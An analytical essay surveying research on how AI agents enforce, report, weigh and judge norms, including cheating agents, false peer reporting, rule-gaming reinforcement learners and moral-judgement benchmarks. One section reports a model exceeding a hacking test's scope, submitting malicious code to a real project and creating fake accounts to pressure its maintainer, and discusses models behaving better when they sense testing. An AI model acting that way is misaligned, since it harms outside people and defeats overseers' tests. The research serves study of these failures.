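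*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) gave the agents more freedom. Seven GPT-4 agents could take a test honestly or cheat for about 30 extra points, then discuss the results. During the discussion, an agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. Each agent's prompt included ratings of its boldness and vengefulness, but no instructions about whom to punish.

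In two of ten rounds with the boldest and most vengeful groups, almost everyone had cheated, and agents that punished cheating were unexpectedly punished themselves because others judged that they were disrupting order. In other rounds, cheats retaliated on behalf of fellow cheats and wrote that they did so to protect a shared strategy and raise their own scores. Horiguchi and colleagues count the punishment of punishers as a metanorm, but if it is one, it protected cheating.

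In 1992, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever else that behaviour leads to. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) applies this result to AI agents. The fact that agents enforce a norm is therefore not evidence that the norm is worth enforcing.

### Reporting, and false reports

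Agents that cannot punish a violation can still report it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt tested peer reporting among language-model agents in three simulated environments. In the first, agents advertised products on social media and competed for users' votes. In the second, they acted as chatbots and competed to give the answers users preferred. In the third, they fished in a shared lake that could run out of fish. Each environment had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and agents could report violations.

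Half of the agents in each population were compliant. The researchers made the other half non-compliant, either through unrelated harmful training or through prompts. At first, any report immediately removed its target, which then earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

Some agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. With the specially trained agents, this made the system almost useless in the advertising and chatbot environments, where it removed compliant agents nearly as fast as non-compliant ones. An advertiser benefits from removing any rival, compliant or not. The same kind of agent reported mostly accurately in the fishing environment, where accurate reports were profitable because removing an agent that overfishes leaves more fish for everyone else.

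The researchers first added a small language model to check each report before anyone was removed. This helped in every setting, but false reporters could try again. Removing anyone who filed a false report deterred some abuse, but honest agents also lost their place after a single mistake.

The best all-round solution was to track how reliable each reporter had been. In its basic form, the score is:

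> reliability = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + false reports)

Every agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. Each report adds the reporting agent's reliability to a running total for the accused agent, and the checker examines the case only when that total reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough, but a report from an agent with a bad record triggers a check only if other reports help bring the total to 2/3.

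An agent could exploit the basic score by mixing true reports with false ones, so the improved version makes each false report count more than the last. If the first counts as 3, the second counts as 6 and the third as 9. The score of an agent with no valid reports falls from 0.67 to 0.33 after one false report and to 0.17 after two. The basic formula would give it 0.40 after two.

The researchers compared five systems across twelve combinations of environment and type of non-compliant agent. They scored each system by how well it removed violators while sparing compliant agents, with 1 equivalent to removing agents at random. With the specially trained agents, the improved reliability system raised the score from 1.33 to 2.76 in advertising, from 1.10 to 2.39 in the chatbot contest and from 3.14 to 4.47 in fishing. This system ranked first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations.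 Removing false reporters outright did better against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, but in one case it scored 0.72, worse than chance.

The improved score has a weakness that may not show up in 15 rounds. The penalties for false reports grow faster than the credit for valid ones, so even a careful reporter eventually ends up with a low score. An honest agent that is wrong one time in ten would still have a reliability of 0.67 after 20 reports, but only about 0.36 after 100. The formula penalizes errors regardless of why the agent made them, whereas people would probably still listen to a colleague who they knew had made ten honest mistakes in a hundred reports.

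The only penalty in these experiments was permanent removal, and agents could not offer an excuse. A language model judged which agents had actually violated the norms. Its verdicts on individual agents matched a more expensive judge's 81–89% of the time, so some of the "compliant" agents had probably broken a norm.

### Why an agent punishes

An agent might punish because someone broke a norm, because punishing pays, or because its prompt says to. The result can look the same in all three cases, so an observer has to change the situation and see whether the agent still punishes:

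| Change | Punishes because of the norm | Punishes because it pays | Punishes because of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing no longer benefits the punisher | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| The same act no longer breaks a norm | Stops | Continues | Depends on the wording |
| The prompt no longer mentions punishing | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| The violator has a good excuse | Punishes less | Continues | Depends on the wording |

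The experimenter could make the first change simply by letting agents punish after the last round of a public goods game, when punishment can no longer improve anyone's future contributions. For the second, the experimenter could let agents overfish with and without a quota, keeping the harm to others the same. The last change is the best test of whether an agent interprets the violation or merely reacts to it.

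The reporting experiments come close to making the first change, because a false report was advantageous in two environments and an accurate one in the third. The specially trained agents mostly reported whatever was advantageous. The compliant agents' reports were more accurate but are harder to interpret, because the prompts stated the norms and asked the agents to report violations. Respect for the norms and obedience to the prompt would therefore have looked the same. In the restaurant study, the prompt is enough to explain the punishing.

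Anagnou and Salge argue that most such experiments cannot show what language models care about on their own, because the experimenter supplies the payoffs. Even when no goal is stated, a model given a public goods game has probably encountered one in its training data. They propose comparing games that have explicit payoffs with situations that leave the model to decide what matters, such as a purchasing agent that has to "get a good deal" while being helpful to the supplier. They would also stop the agents from punishing and rewarding each other, to see whether a shared pattern of behaviour depends on enforcement.

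People's motives for punishing are mixed too, so an agent can resemble them without having a pure motive. Someone may report a speeding taxi both out of concern for children and because it belongs to a rival company. If the report is accurate and the person would have reported a friend for the same thing, the rivalry does not matter much.

Similar doubts apply to the agent being sanctioned. Anagnou and Salge warn that a language-model agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before. If harsher sanctions make the apologies longer but don't change the behaviour, they are not affecting anything the agent acts to protect.

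## Making norms count in the agent's own decisions

Norms affect an agent's conduct only if it uses them to choose between actions. A self-driving taxi could detect other vehicles' violations, judge them fairly and report them accurately, yet still speed whenever its own passenger was in a hurry. The oldest way to build norms into an agent's choices is to rank them against its other reasons for acting, though later designs mostly use numbers instead.

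### Ranking obligations and desires

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) adds obligations to the beliefs, intentions and desires of BDI agents. Each of the four components contains if-then rules, which the agent uses to build a list of things that are true or that it will bring about. The agent starts with what it observes and adds everything that follows from its beliefs. It then adds one conclusion from the next component in its ranking, returns to its beliefs to work out the consequences, and repeats this until the list stops growing. It skips any rule whose conclusion contradicts something already on the list, so higher-ranked components override lower-ranked ones.

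Suppose an agent intends to go to a conference and wants to stay in a good hotel. It has an obligation not to spend too much, so it can have an expensive flight or a good hotel but not both. A secretary has already booked an expensive flight. Two agents that both rank beliefs first and intentions second can still end up in different hotels:

- The social agent ranks obligations above desires. It adds the duty not to spend too much, and its beliefs then imply a cheap hotel. By the time it gets to its desire for a good hotel, the list already rules one out.
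- The selfish agent ranks desires above obligations. It adds the good hotel first and goes over budget.

Broersen and colleagues consider only six of the 24 possible rankings, those that put beliefs first. An agent that ranked desires above beliefs would be prone to wishful thinking. If it wanted a long holiday but couldn't get time off work, it would conclude that it was going on holiday, while still believing that it had no time off.

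Even a social agent can break its obligations if it ranks its intentions above them. For example, once it has decided to go to the cinema, it will go despite a duty to visit its mother, unless something makes it reconsider. This makes its behaviour stable, but some of its violations then come from stubbornness rather than selfishness.

The agent may also have to consider duties that don't exist yet. In another example, Al is obliged to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, but can't do both. If he decides against Bob's task, he must tell Bob. The task may be trivial, but Al will look unreliable if he doesn't tell Bob, so this further duty could affect which task he should choose. A fuller version of BOID therefore works out several complete lists before picking one, although the paper leaves open how it should pick.

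A ranking's main weakness is that it ignores how much is at stake. A social taxi would put even a minor obligation ahead of its strongest desire. If its designer had entered the passenger's survival as a desire, the taxi would drive a dying passenger to hospital at 50 km/h. A selfish taxi, which ranks desires first, would speed just to save ten seconds.

*Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2013) describes another architecture, NoA, in which obligations are an agent's only motivation, so it has no desires to rank. Prohibitions restrict how it may act. The agent always tries to comply, and breaks norms mainly when they conflict with each other. This could suit a clerical task with a complete rulebook, but the agent has no reason of its own to make an exception that the rulebook lacks.

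### Fear, greed and shame

Agents designed by Fabiola López y López and colleagues do have goals of their own, and decide whether to comply by following one of several strategies:

- Fear: obey every norm that carries a sanction.
- Pressure: obey a norm if the sanction would harm the agent's goals.
- Greed: obey norms that carry a reward.
- Opportunism: obey only norms that benefit the agent.
- Rebellion: obey no norms.

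A €100 fine would stop a fearful taxi agent from speeding. It would also stop one that responds to pressure, unless its owner was rich enough not to mind the fine. A greedy agent would speed, because drivers get no reward for keeping to the limit. Criado and colleagues object that such agents have no motive to comply when they lack information about enforcement, whereas people follow many norms that carry neither sanctions nor rewards.

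Their own model adds emotions, following the social theorist Jon Elster's account of why people comply. It is meant for a program that plans a driver's route and recommends speeds. For each norm, the program calculates its willingness to comply, from −1 to 1:

> willingness = (*a* × self-interest + *b* × sanctions and rewards + *c* × emotions) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* represent the agent's personality. The agent forms a desire to comply if its willingness is above a threshold, such as 0.1, and a desire to do the opposite if it is below −0.1. Between those values, it ignores the norm.

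In the main example, the norm is to slow down in heavy rain. The driver has a fast new car and wants to show it off in a crowded area:

| Factor | How the program calculates it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The driver's desire not to slow down has a strength of 0.9. | −0.9 |
| Sanctions and rewards | Fines are low there, so the desire to avoid one has a strength of 0.25. There is no reward. | 0.25 |
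| Emotions | Shame is 1, because the norm has the highest importance. Fear of an accident is also 1. | 1 |

With equal weights, the average is about 0.12, just above the threshold, so the agent decides to comply. But the resulting desire to slow down has a strength of only 0.29, compared with 0.9 for the desire to drive fast. A separate process, for which Criado and colleagues rely on earlier work, has to resolve the conflict. The agent could therefore decide to comply and still recommend driving fast.

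The emotion score combines two numbers. Shame equals the importance that society gives the norm, from 0 to 1. Fear measures how bad the expected consequences of a violation are, and becomes negative (hope) if they are good. If fear is positive, the score is:

> emotions = shame + fear − (shame × fear)

When shame is 1, as here, the score is 1 however large the fear is. The fear formula weights the consequences by their probabilities and then divides by the total probability. With only one possible consequence, the probability cancels out, so a 1% chance of an accident would produce as much fear as the 25% chance in the example, though a real driver would probably fear the 1% chance less.

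Criado and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of the rain example for each of seven personalities. An agent that considered only self-interest never decided to slow down, and usually decided to speed up. One that considered only sanctions complied in most cases, but ignored the norm where fines were low. One that considered only emotions complied almost every time. The researchers call the sanctions-only and emotions-only agents norm-abiding because they never decided to violate the norm. But an agent that keeps the same speed when it has a duty to slow down also violates the norm.

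In a second set of simulations, with random norms and goals, agents that considered only self-interest or only sanctions obeyed about as many norms as they violated. Emotional agents obeyed the most norms, because shame in this model can only favour compliance. When every norm was important to society, emotional agents followed almost all of them, whatever the norms required.

These results follow from the formulas, so they show that the program works as designed, not that people decide this way. Criado and colleagues left experiments with people for later. They also say they are not trying to build emotional agents. The number they call shame is an estimate of how much society cares about a norm, and the agent can use it without feeling anything.

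### A cost for breaking a norm

One useful property of this number is that it doesn't depend on anyone watching. The same is true of the simpler violation cost that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents incur when they break a norm they believe in. If the agent is unsure whether the norm exists, the cost shrinks in proportion:

> value of violating = gain − (probability of detection × fine) − (belief in the norm × violation cost)

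If complying is worth 0, the agent breaks the norm whenever this value is positive. Suppose speeding gains a taxi 10 points, the probability of detection is 0.2 and the fine is 30. The expected fine is 6, so a purely self-interested taxi gains 4 points on average and speeds. If the taxi is 90% confident that the norm exists, a violation cost above about 4.4 is enough to stop it, because 0.9 × 4.4 is about 4. Without monitoring, there is no expected fine, so the violation cost has to exceed about 11.1.

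The table compares four taxis with the same 90% belief in the norm:

| Taxi | Value of speeding with monitoring | Value of speeding without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| No violation cost, fine of 30 | 4 (speeds) | 10 (speeds) |
| No violation cost, fine of 60 | −2 (complies) | 10 (speeds) |
| Violation cost of 6, fine of 30 | −1.4 (complies) | 4.6 (speeds) |
| Violation cost of 12, fine of 30 | −6.8 (complies) | −0.8 (complies) |

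The last three taxis behave identically when monitored, although the second complies only to avoid the fine. Once the cameras are removed, only the fourth still obeys the norm at this level of temptation, and it does so for the norm's own sake. The third also has some internal reason to comply, but it isn't strong enough without a possible fine.

Changing the taxi's beliefs is another way to tell fear from something like obligation. Suppose the taxi hears that the city may have abolished the speed limit but forgotten to switch off the cameras. A taxi that only fears fines has no reason to change its behaviour. The fourth taxi's internal reason for complying weakens as its belief in the norm falls. If that belief dropped from 0.9 to 0.1, speeding would be worth 2.8 points even with monitoring, so the taxi would speed. A rumour that the cameras were broken would change the behaviour of the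 taxi that fears fines but not that of the fourth.

### Weighing reasons for and against

Slavkovik and colleagues object to collapsing reasons into a single score. They adapt the philosopher Chris Tucker's model of practical reasoning, in which a reason for choosing one option over another has two weights. Its justifying weight measures how strongly it supports that option, and its requiring weight measures how strongly it counts against choosing the other. An option is acceptable if the justifying weight for it is at least as large as the requiring weight against it.

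They apply this to the activists who post images of breastfeeding on a platform that bans them. An activist can obey, post secretly or protest openly. For the choice between protesting and obeying, they use these numbers:

| Reason | Support for the option | Weight against the other option |
|---|---|---|
| Protest: public health | 3 | 2 |
| Protest: pressure for reform | 3 | 2 |
| Protest: taking an open stance | 2 | 1 |
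| **Total for protest** | **8** | **5** |
| Obey: avoiding a ban | 2 | 2 |
| Obey: preserving general compliance | 2 | 1 |
| **Total for obeying** | **4** | **3** |

Protest is acceptable because the weight supporting it (8) exceeds the weight against it (3). Obeying is unacceptable (4 for, 5 against), so the activist is required to protest. Protest also beats secret posting (3 for, 4 against), mainly because covert posts rarely create pressure for reform.

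Two weights let the model distinguish what an agent may do from what it must do. If the reasons for protest supported it just as strongly but didn't count against obeying, both options would be acceptable, and the activist would have no duty to protest. A third number, the commending weight, ranks the acceptable options. A single score could rank protest above obeying, but it wouldn't show whether obeying was wrong or merely less admirable.

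A small change in the numbers can alter the example's verdict. If avoiding a ban had a support of 3 instead of 2, obeying would become acceptable. Slavkovik and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the method, and don't explain how an agent should arrive at them. The model also mixes fear of sanctions with respect for norms. Of the two reasons for obeying, only preserving general compliance resembles a concern for the norm. The other is to avoid a ban, so an agent could use this model while caring only about its account.

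### Putting violations before reward

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) argues against treating a violation as a penalty. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. If there is no upper limit on reward, the agent may find a reward large enough to outweigh any fixed penalty. Cancelling the reward after a violation doesn't work either, because it would also cancel losses, and a second violation would have no further effect.

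Alcaraz compares such an agent to Pinocchio, who will do anything for a reward and needs Jiminy Cricket as an external conscience. In his system, π-NoCCHIO, a program called the judge serves as the conscience. It represents the views of several stakeholders as arguments for and against applying a norm. For example, the law forbids stopping on the road, but the taxi company argues that taxis may stop briefly to pick up passengers. The police argue that this exception doesn't apply if there is parking nearby. If the police's argument stands, stopping on the road is a violation.

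The agent learns two separate estimates for each action, one of the reward it will lead to and one of the violations. It first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, and then picks the one with the highest expected reward. Suppose the taxi has to collect a waiting customer near a car park:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
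| Drive to the car park at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive to the car park at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive to the car park at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the car park at 50. If violations were penalised instead, the penalty for each one would have to exceed 40 points to produce the same choice, or 940 points if the customer were worth 1,000.

The agent can put avoiding violations first without treating the speed limit as absolute, because exceptions are applied before it chooses what to do. If the judge accepts that the limit doesn't apply to a taxi with a dying passenger, speeding to hospital isn't a violation. This is risky because someone has to supply the argument for each exception, and without that argument the taxi would obey the limit whatever the consequences.

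Alcaraz tested the system on a small grid with roads, pavements, passengers and a destination. In one version, after two million training steps, the agent earned 77 of a possible 79 points without violating any norms. In another, it earned the maximum in an unexpected way. The rules allowed a taxi with a passenger to drive fast in the evening, because the customer would then be late. Waiting to pick up the passenger no longer reduced the agent's reward, so it learned to wait until evening so that it could drive fast.

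Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The agent never broke the rule, but it made its passenger late to use an exception meant for late passengers. A person who did this would seem to respect the wording of the rule and not its purpose. Giving priority to avoiding violations prevents an agent from breaking a norm for more reward, but doesn't give it any concern for what the norm protects.

A strict ranking can also be too rigid, since even a tiny difference in expected violations outweighs any difference in reward. Alcaraz tried adding a tolerance margin. If one action has no expected violations and a reward of 10, and another has 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15, an agent with a margin of 0.3 considers both and picks the second. In another test, an agent with a margin of 1 cut across the pavement to earn more, while the strict agent took the legal route. The margin adds flexibility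 but brings back some of the trade-offs that the strict ranking was meant to prevent.

### Agents that depart from their orders

A user's instructions can also conflict with other norms. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) studies agents that depart from an assigned task for moral reasons. It compares five designs in a simulated rescue. A user tells the agent to save one person, but the agent could also help four others. Each can be saved only if the agent reaches them in time. The agent must also consider a norm against entering hazard zones.

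- The amoral agent goes straight for the assigned person and ignores everything else.
- The utilitarian agent makes detours to help others when this increases a score based mostly on how many people are saved or lost.
- The deontic agent sticks to its task but avoids hazard zones.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent makes detours, but avoids hazard zones.
- The dutiful agent does the same, but makes a detour only if it can still save the assigned person in time.

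The researchers ran each design on the same 1,000 random maps. When hazard zones slowed the agents down, the deontic agent saved the assigned person 81.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the amoral agent. This is weak evidence that respecting norms improves performance, because the norm happened to keep the agent out of those zones.

The researchers then removed the extra time cost but kept the norm. The amoral agent now saved the assigned person every time, the deontic and dutiful agents 81.1% of the time, the utilitarian agent 63.3% and the utilitarian-deontic agent 50.7%. The dutiful agent also saved more people in total than the utilitarian-deontic agent, an average of 1.54 against 1.36. So an agent that keeps its commitments can do more good than one that takes every chance to help, even by the standard of the agent that takes every chance.

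The second experiment also shows a drawback of obeying the norm. Hazard zones covered up to a fifth of the map, and the dutiful agent failed to save the assigned person in about a fifth of the scenarios. Most of these people were probably trapped inside a hazard zone, and the agent left them there even though going in would have taken no extra time. Many people would think a rescue justifies breaking a norm against entering dangerous places, but this agent never breaks the norm, although it is flexible about its orders.

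### A price or an obligation?

The taxi with a violation cost of 12 keeps to the speed limit on an empty road with no cameras, as a conscientious driver would. But it does so only because the gain from speeding, 10, is slightly less than 0.9 × 12, or 10.8. If a passenger raised the gain to 11, it would speed. A critic would say that this taxi has no sense of justice, because it would break the limit for any large enough gain.

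Joseph Raz's account of obligation makes this objection more exact. He argued that an obligation is partly an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. If someone has promised to keep a secret, the money a newspaper offers for the secret shouldn't count in their decision at all, however much it is. A violation cost only adds another number to the sum, so it doesn't exclude any other reason.

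However, an obligation shouldn't exclude every other consideration. Most people think a driver with a dying passenger should speed, so the obligation to obey the speed limit can't exclude saving a life. More plausibly, it excludes some reasons, such as money and convenience, but not others. A designer could build this by ranking the avoidance of violations above saving money and time, while still weighing violations against threats to life. If an obligation differs from a penalty because it excludes certain trade-offs, a machine can have obligations in this sense, but a single penalty for violations isn't enough to create them.

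People aren't entirely consistent about exclusion either. Many honest people would tell a small lie for a large enough sum, and we don't usually conclude that they were honest only because no one had offered them enough. Whether they still regard the lie as wrong matters more. Someone who breaks a promise for a good reason may still owe an apology, whereas someone who has paid for a train ticket owes nothing further. A taxi that only subtracts a penalty for speeding likewise has nothing left to put right afterwards. A designer could add duties to report the violation or compensate anyone affected, much as Al must tell Bob when he won't do his task.

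Another objection is that a sense of justice requires feeling. People feel guilty about their own violations and resent other people's. Psychopaths can recognise violations without caring about them, and they seem to lack something that matters. On this view, giving an agent a number called "shame" does not make it feel ashamed.

A functionalist would reply that these feelings matter because of what they do. Guilt makes people avoid violations when nobody is watching, admit to them and make amends. Resentment makes people object when someone else is wronged, even if they gain nothing by it. If some state in a machine had all of these effects and changed in response to good arguments, the machine would have a sense of justice in every way that affects other people. Whether it also felt anything would be a separate question, which nobody can answer by observing its behavior.

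The reply seems right about what a designer can aim for, but it sets a high standard. A violation cost has only the first of these effects. The cost also doesn't depend on the norm's content. Once Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents believed there was a norm against moving while facing east, they attached the same cost to doing so as to stealing apples. Such an agent has something like a sense of obligation, because it treats the existence of a norm as a reason to comply. A sense of justice would also require it to tell a fair norm from a pointless or cruel one, and to care more about the fair one.

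Joel Leibo and colleagues question whether people weigh gains and losses at all when they follow norms, which avoids the dispute about what value to put on a violation. In their theory of appropriateness, a person asks, in effect, "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?" and acts on the answer. A taxi built on this principle would slow down because that is what a taxi does in a 50 zone, without comparing a gain of 10 with a loss of 10.8. This fits everyday experience, since few people in a queue calculate whether pushing in would be worthwhile.

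The theory also suits language models, which learn from text about what people do in many situations. But an agent that only does what is usual has the same difficulty with cruel customs as one penalized for breaking norms. If every taxi in a city refused passengers of a certain religion, an agent driving a taxi there would refuse them too. To object, it would need a standard other than local practice, or a different idea of what kind of agent it is.

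### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

Designers who program in a penalty for breaking a norm can look up its value, but a language-model agent has no such number, and what it says about a norm may not reliably predict what it will do. For example, in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

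In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute, AISI (2026), reports that no real-world harm resulted. AISI then replayed the situation in simulations to find out why the model had done this.

The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and attacking a simulated person in a hacking test breaks no norm. But this belief does not seem to fully explain the attacks. In the institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, if they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

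They also found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that people were simulated. Models from other companies showed similar results, although the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

The model could therefore apply the norm when someone asked about it, but its answer had little influence on what it did when the norm conflicted with its goal. In terms of the earlier formula, its belief in the norm multiplied by its violation cost was too small to outweigh finishing the task. The experiment can't fully separate these two factors. The model may have believed that the target was real and attacked anyway, or it may have concluded while working on the task that the target was simulated. The second possibility would make its conduct less callous but not much more reassuring, because a person who decides on bad evidence that a victim isn't real, just when the victim is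 in the way, has little excuse.

Asking a model whether an act is wrong is therefore a poor test of whether it will avoid doing it. It is also risky to dismiss bad behaviour in a test because the model wrote that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Anthropic found that the kind of biased reasoning Mythos 5 displayed has become less common across its models, and suspects changes in training are responsible. It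 couldn't identify a single root cause of the original behaviour, and its checks before releasing Mythos 5 hadn't revealed how serious the problem was.

The two explanations match the two kinds of taxi that behave identically in front of a camera. Better training could have given the newer models something like a higher violation cost, in which case they should also attack less when they have no reason to suspect a test. If they held back because they thought someone was watching, they may be like the taxi that obeys the speed limit only to avoid a fine. A lower attack rate among models that recognise the test fits either explanation.

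## Testing whether an agent judges violations as people do

An agent's judgements of violations may not predict its own conduct, but they directly affect people when its job is to judge, as in moderating a forum or reviewing traffic fines. A tester can compare these judgements with human ones. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise existing tests for using ready-made stories with the moral features already pointed out, for scoring verdicts instead of reasoning, and for rarely checking whether a model notices that it needs more information.

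### A test in five steps

Suppose a city wants to know whether a language model judges speeding taxis as its residents do. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the people and the judgement. The city could ask residents, taxi drivers or magistrates. It could ask whether the taxi broke the rule, how much blame it deserves or whether its owner should pay. Deciding this in advance stops the tester from picking whichever group or question the model happens to match.
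2. Write pairs of cases that differ in one morally relevant fact. For example, a taxi speeds past a school at midnight in one case and at closing time in the other. If people blame the second taxi more and the model doesn't, it is missing something, even if many of its verdicts are right. These pairs rule out a crude rule such as "always blame the driver".
3. Add pairs that differ only in wording. The tester can write "cab" instead of "taxi" or reverse the order of the answers. If the verdict changes, the model is reacting to something other than the violation. People should judge these pairs too, since wording may also affect them.
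4. Measure how far people agree with each other. If two residents picked at random give the same verdict 70% of the time, a model that matches a random resident 68% of the time is doing almost as well as another resident would. This step prevents the tester from counting ordinary human disagreement as the model's error. The tester should also give the model each case several times, to find out how often its verdict changes by chance.
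5. Compare. The tester checks overall agreement, the changes within each pair and the spread of verdicts, each with a margin of error. A high score on the first can then no longer hide a failure on the others.

The result of a test depends on which people the agent is compared with. Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million human moral judgements, learned mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A test that uses the same judgements can't show that a model judges as people in Lagos or Jakarta do.

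The second and third steps are both necessary because a model can be stable without being right. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model to argue about moral questions. Reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs before training and 6.6% afterwards. But when given each side's account of a dispute in turn, the model agreed with whoever was telling the story about as often after training (44.0% of the time) as before (45.3%).

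### Dogs in a restaurant

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) ran an experiment close to this design in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*. They asked 115 people and four language models from 2024 whether someone had broken a rule. For each of four rules, the cases varied in whether the person violated the rule's wording and whether they defeated its purpose. One rule bans dogs from a restaurant so that noisy pets won't disturb the customers. Bringing in a noisy dog violates both the wording and the purpose, a quiet guide dog violates only the wording, and a squawking parrot violates only the purpose. In the fourth case, someone has lunch with a friend, which violates neither.

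A rule's wording and its purpose both affected the judgements of people and of all four models. The original cases were already online, so the models might have memorised them. The researchers therefore wrote new cases, and the same pattern appeared. People and every model gave the wording slightly less weight in the new cases. The researchers hadn't expected this change in people, and memorised answers could hardly explain why the models showed it too.

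The researchers then tested four newer models with differently worded instructions and a reversed answer scale. Across models and set-ups, the correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was about 0.78 or higher, with a median of 0.91. The models reproduced human disagreement less well. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of people's answers to the same case averaged 1.16 on a seven-point scale, while the models' averaged between 0.57 and 0.70, even though the researchers had adjusted the models' randomness to match people as closely as possible. A model can therefore match people's average rating and still miss the minority who think that the guide dog breaks the rule.

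### How many cases are enough

A score from a limited number of cases is only an estimate. If a model matches people in a proportion *p* of *n* independent cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

> margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The best model scored 58% on Yu and colleagues' benchmark. If that score came from 100 cases, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100), or about 10 percentage points, so the model's true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 68%. With 1,000 cases, the margin would be about 3 points. For the benchmark's 7,639 questions, the formula gives about 1 point, but this is too small because the questions aren't independent. Yu and colleagues often asked about several people in the same story, and used each story in both English and Chinese.

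Suppose one model scores 58% and another 55%, each on its own set of 1,000 cases. The margin of error for the difference is about 4.3 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 100 cases each, the margin would be nearly 14 points.

A tester can do better by giving both models the same cases and looking at those where only one of them matched people. If the first model matched people in 60 of 90 such cases, the gap is still 3 points, but its margin of error is just under 2 points, so the first model is probably better. If it matched them in 180 of 330 such cases, the gap is also 3 points, but the margin is about 3.6, so the tester can't tell which model is better.

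Testing many models also tends to inflate the best score. If 32 models all had a true agreement rate of 50% and their errors were independent, the best of them would typically score about 60% on 100 cases by luck. That model would probably score lower on new cases.

### Retelling the same story

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested the effect of wording on a large scale. They collected 2,939 posts about personal disputes from the Reddit forum that Yu and colleagues also used, and had a language model rewrite each one in 11 ways. Four other models, all released by early 2025, then decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. They could also decline to give a verdict. In a separate test with 100 of the original posts, the researchers changed the instructions instead of the story.

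| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (same post, asked again) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| Small edit, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Added sentence meant to persuade | 10.8% |
| First-person retelling without the forum's jargon | 21.3% |
| Third-person retelling | 27.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
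| No instructions or list of verdicts | 55.0% |

Small edits to a story changed no more verdicts than asking again about the unedited story did, but the retellings changed far more. Of the verdicts that changed with the story, 58% switched between blaming the narrator and clearing them. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict.

Much of the 27.3% probably comes from removing the forum's style rather than from the third person itself, since the first-person retelling changed nearly as many verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a retelling can subtly alter how deliberate an act seems. They didn't give the retellings to people, who might also judge "I kept the chair" differently from "the main person kept the chair". The experiment therefore shows that these models' verdicts depend on how a story is told, but not whether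 they depend on it more than people's do.

The 55% also needs careful interpretation because, without a list of verdicts, the models mostly gave advice, which another model had to classify. When two people classified a sample of the same answers, they agreed only 66% of the time. Still, the rate at which models blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, which is a large drop even for a noisy measure. If a city tested its model with a multiple-choice form and then let drivers chat with it, the test would measure something quite different from how the model responds to drivers.

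Rewording does not always have such effects. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a test in which models choose which of two things to protect first, such as a dog in a raincoat or an unframed watercolour left out in the rain. Paraphrasing 262 of these questions produced no reliable change in four models' choices. Wording probably matters less in a short question with two clear options than in a long account of a quarrel.

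### Adding an emotion

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added an emotion to short descriptions of what someone did. For example, "buying a purebred puppy" instead of adopting one became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy", or the same sentence with "remorse" in place of "joy". Seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 7. Positive emotions usually raised the ratings and negative ones often lowered them. Qwen-3-8B's ratings shifted the most, by an average of 1.21 points up and 1.15 points down.

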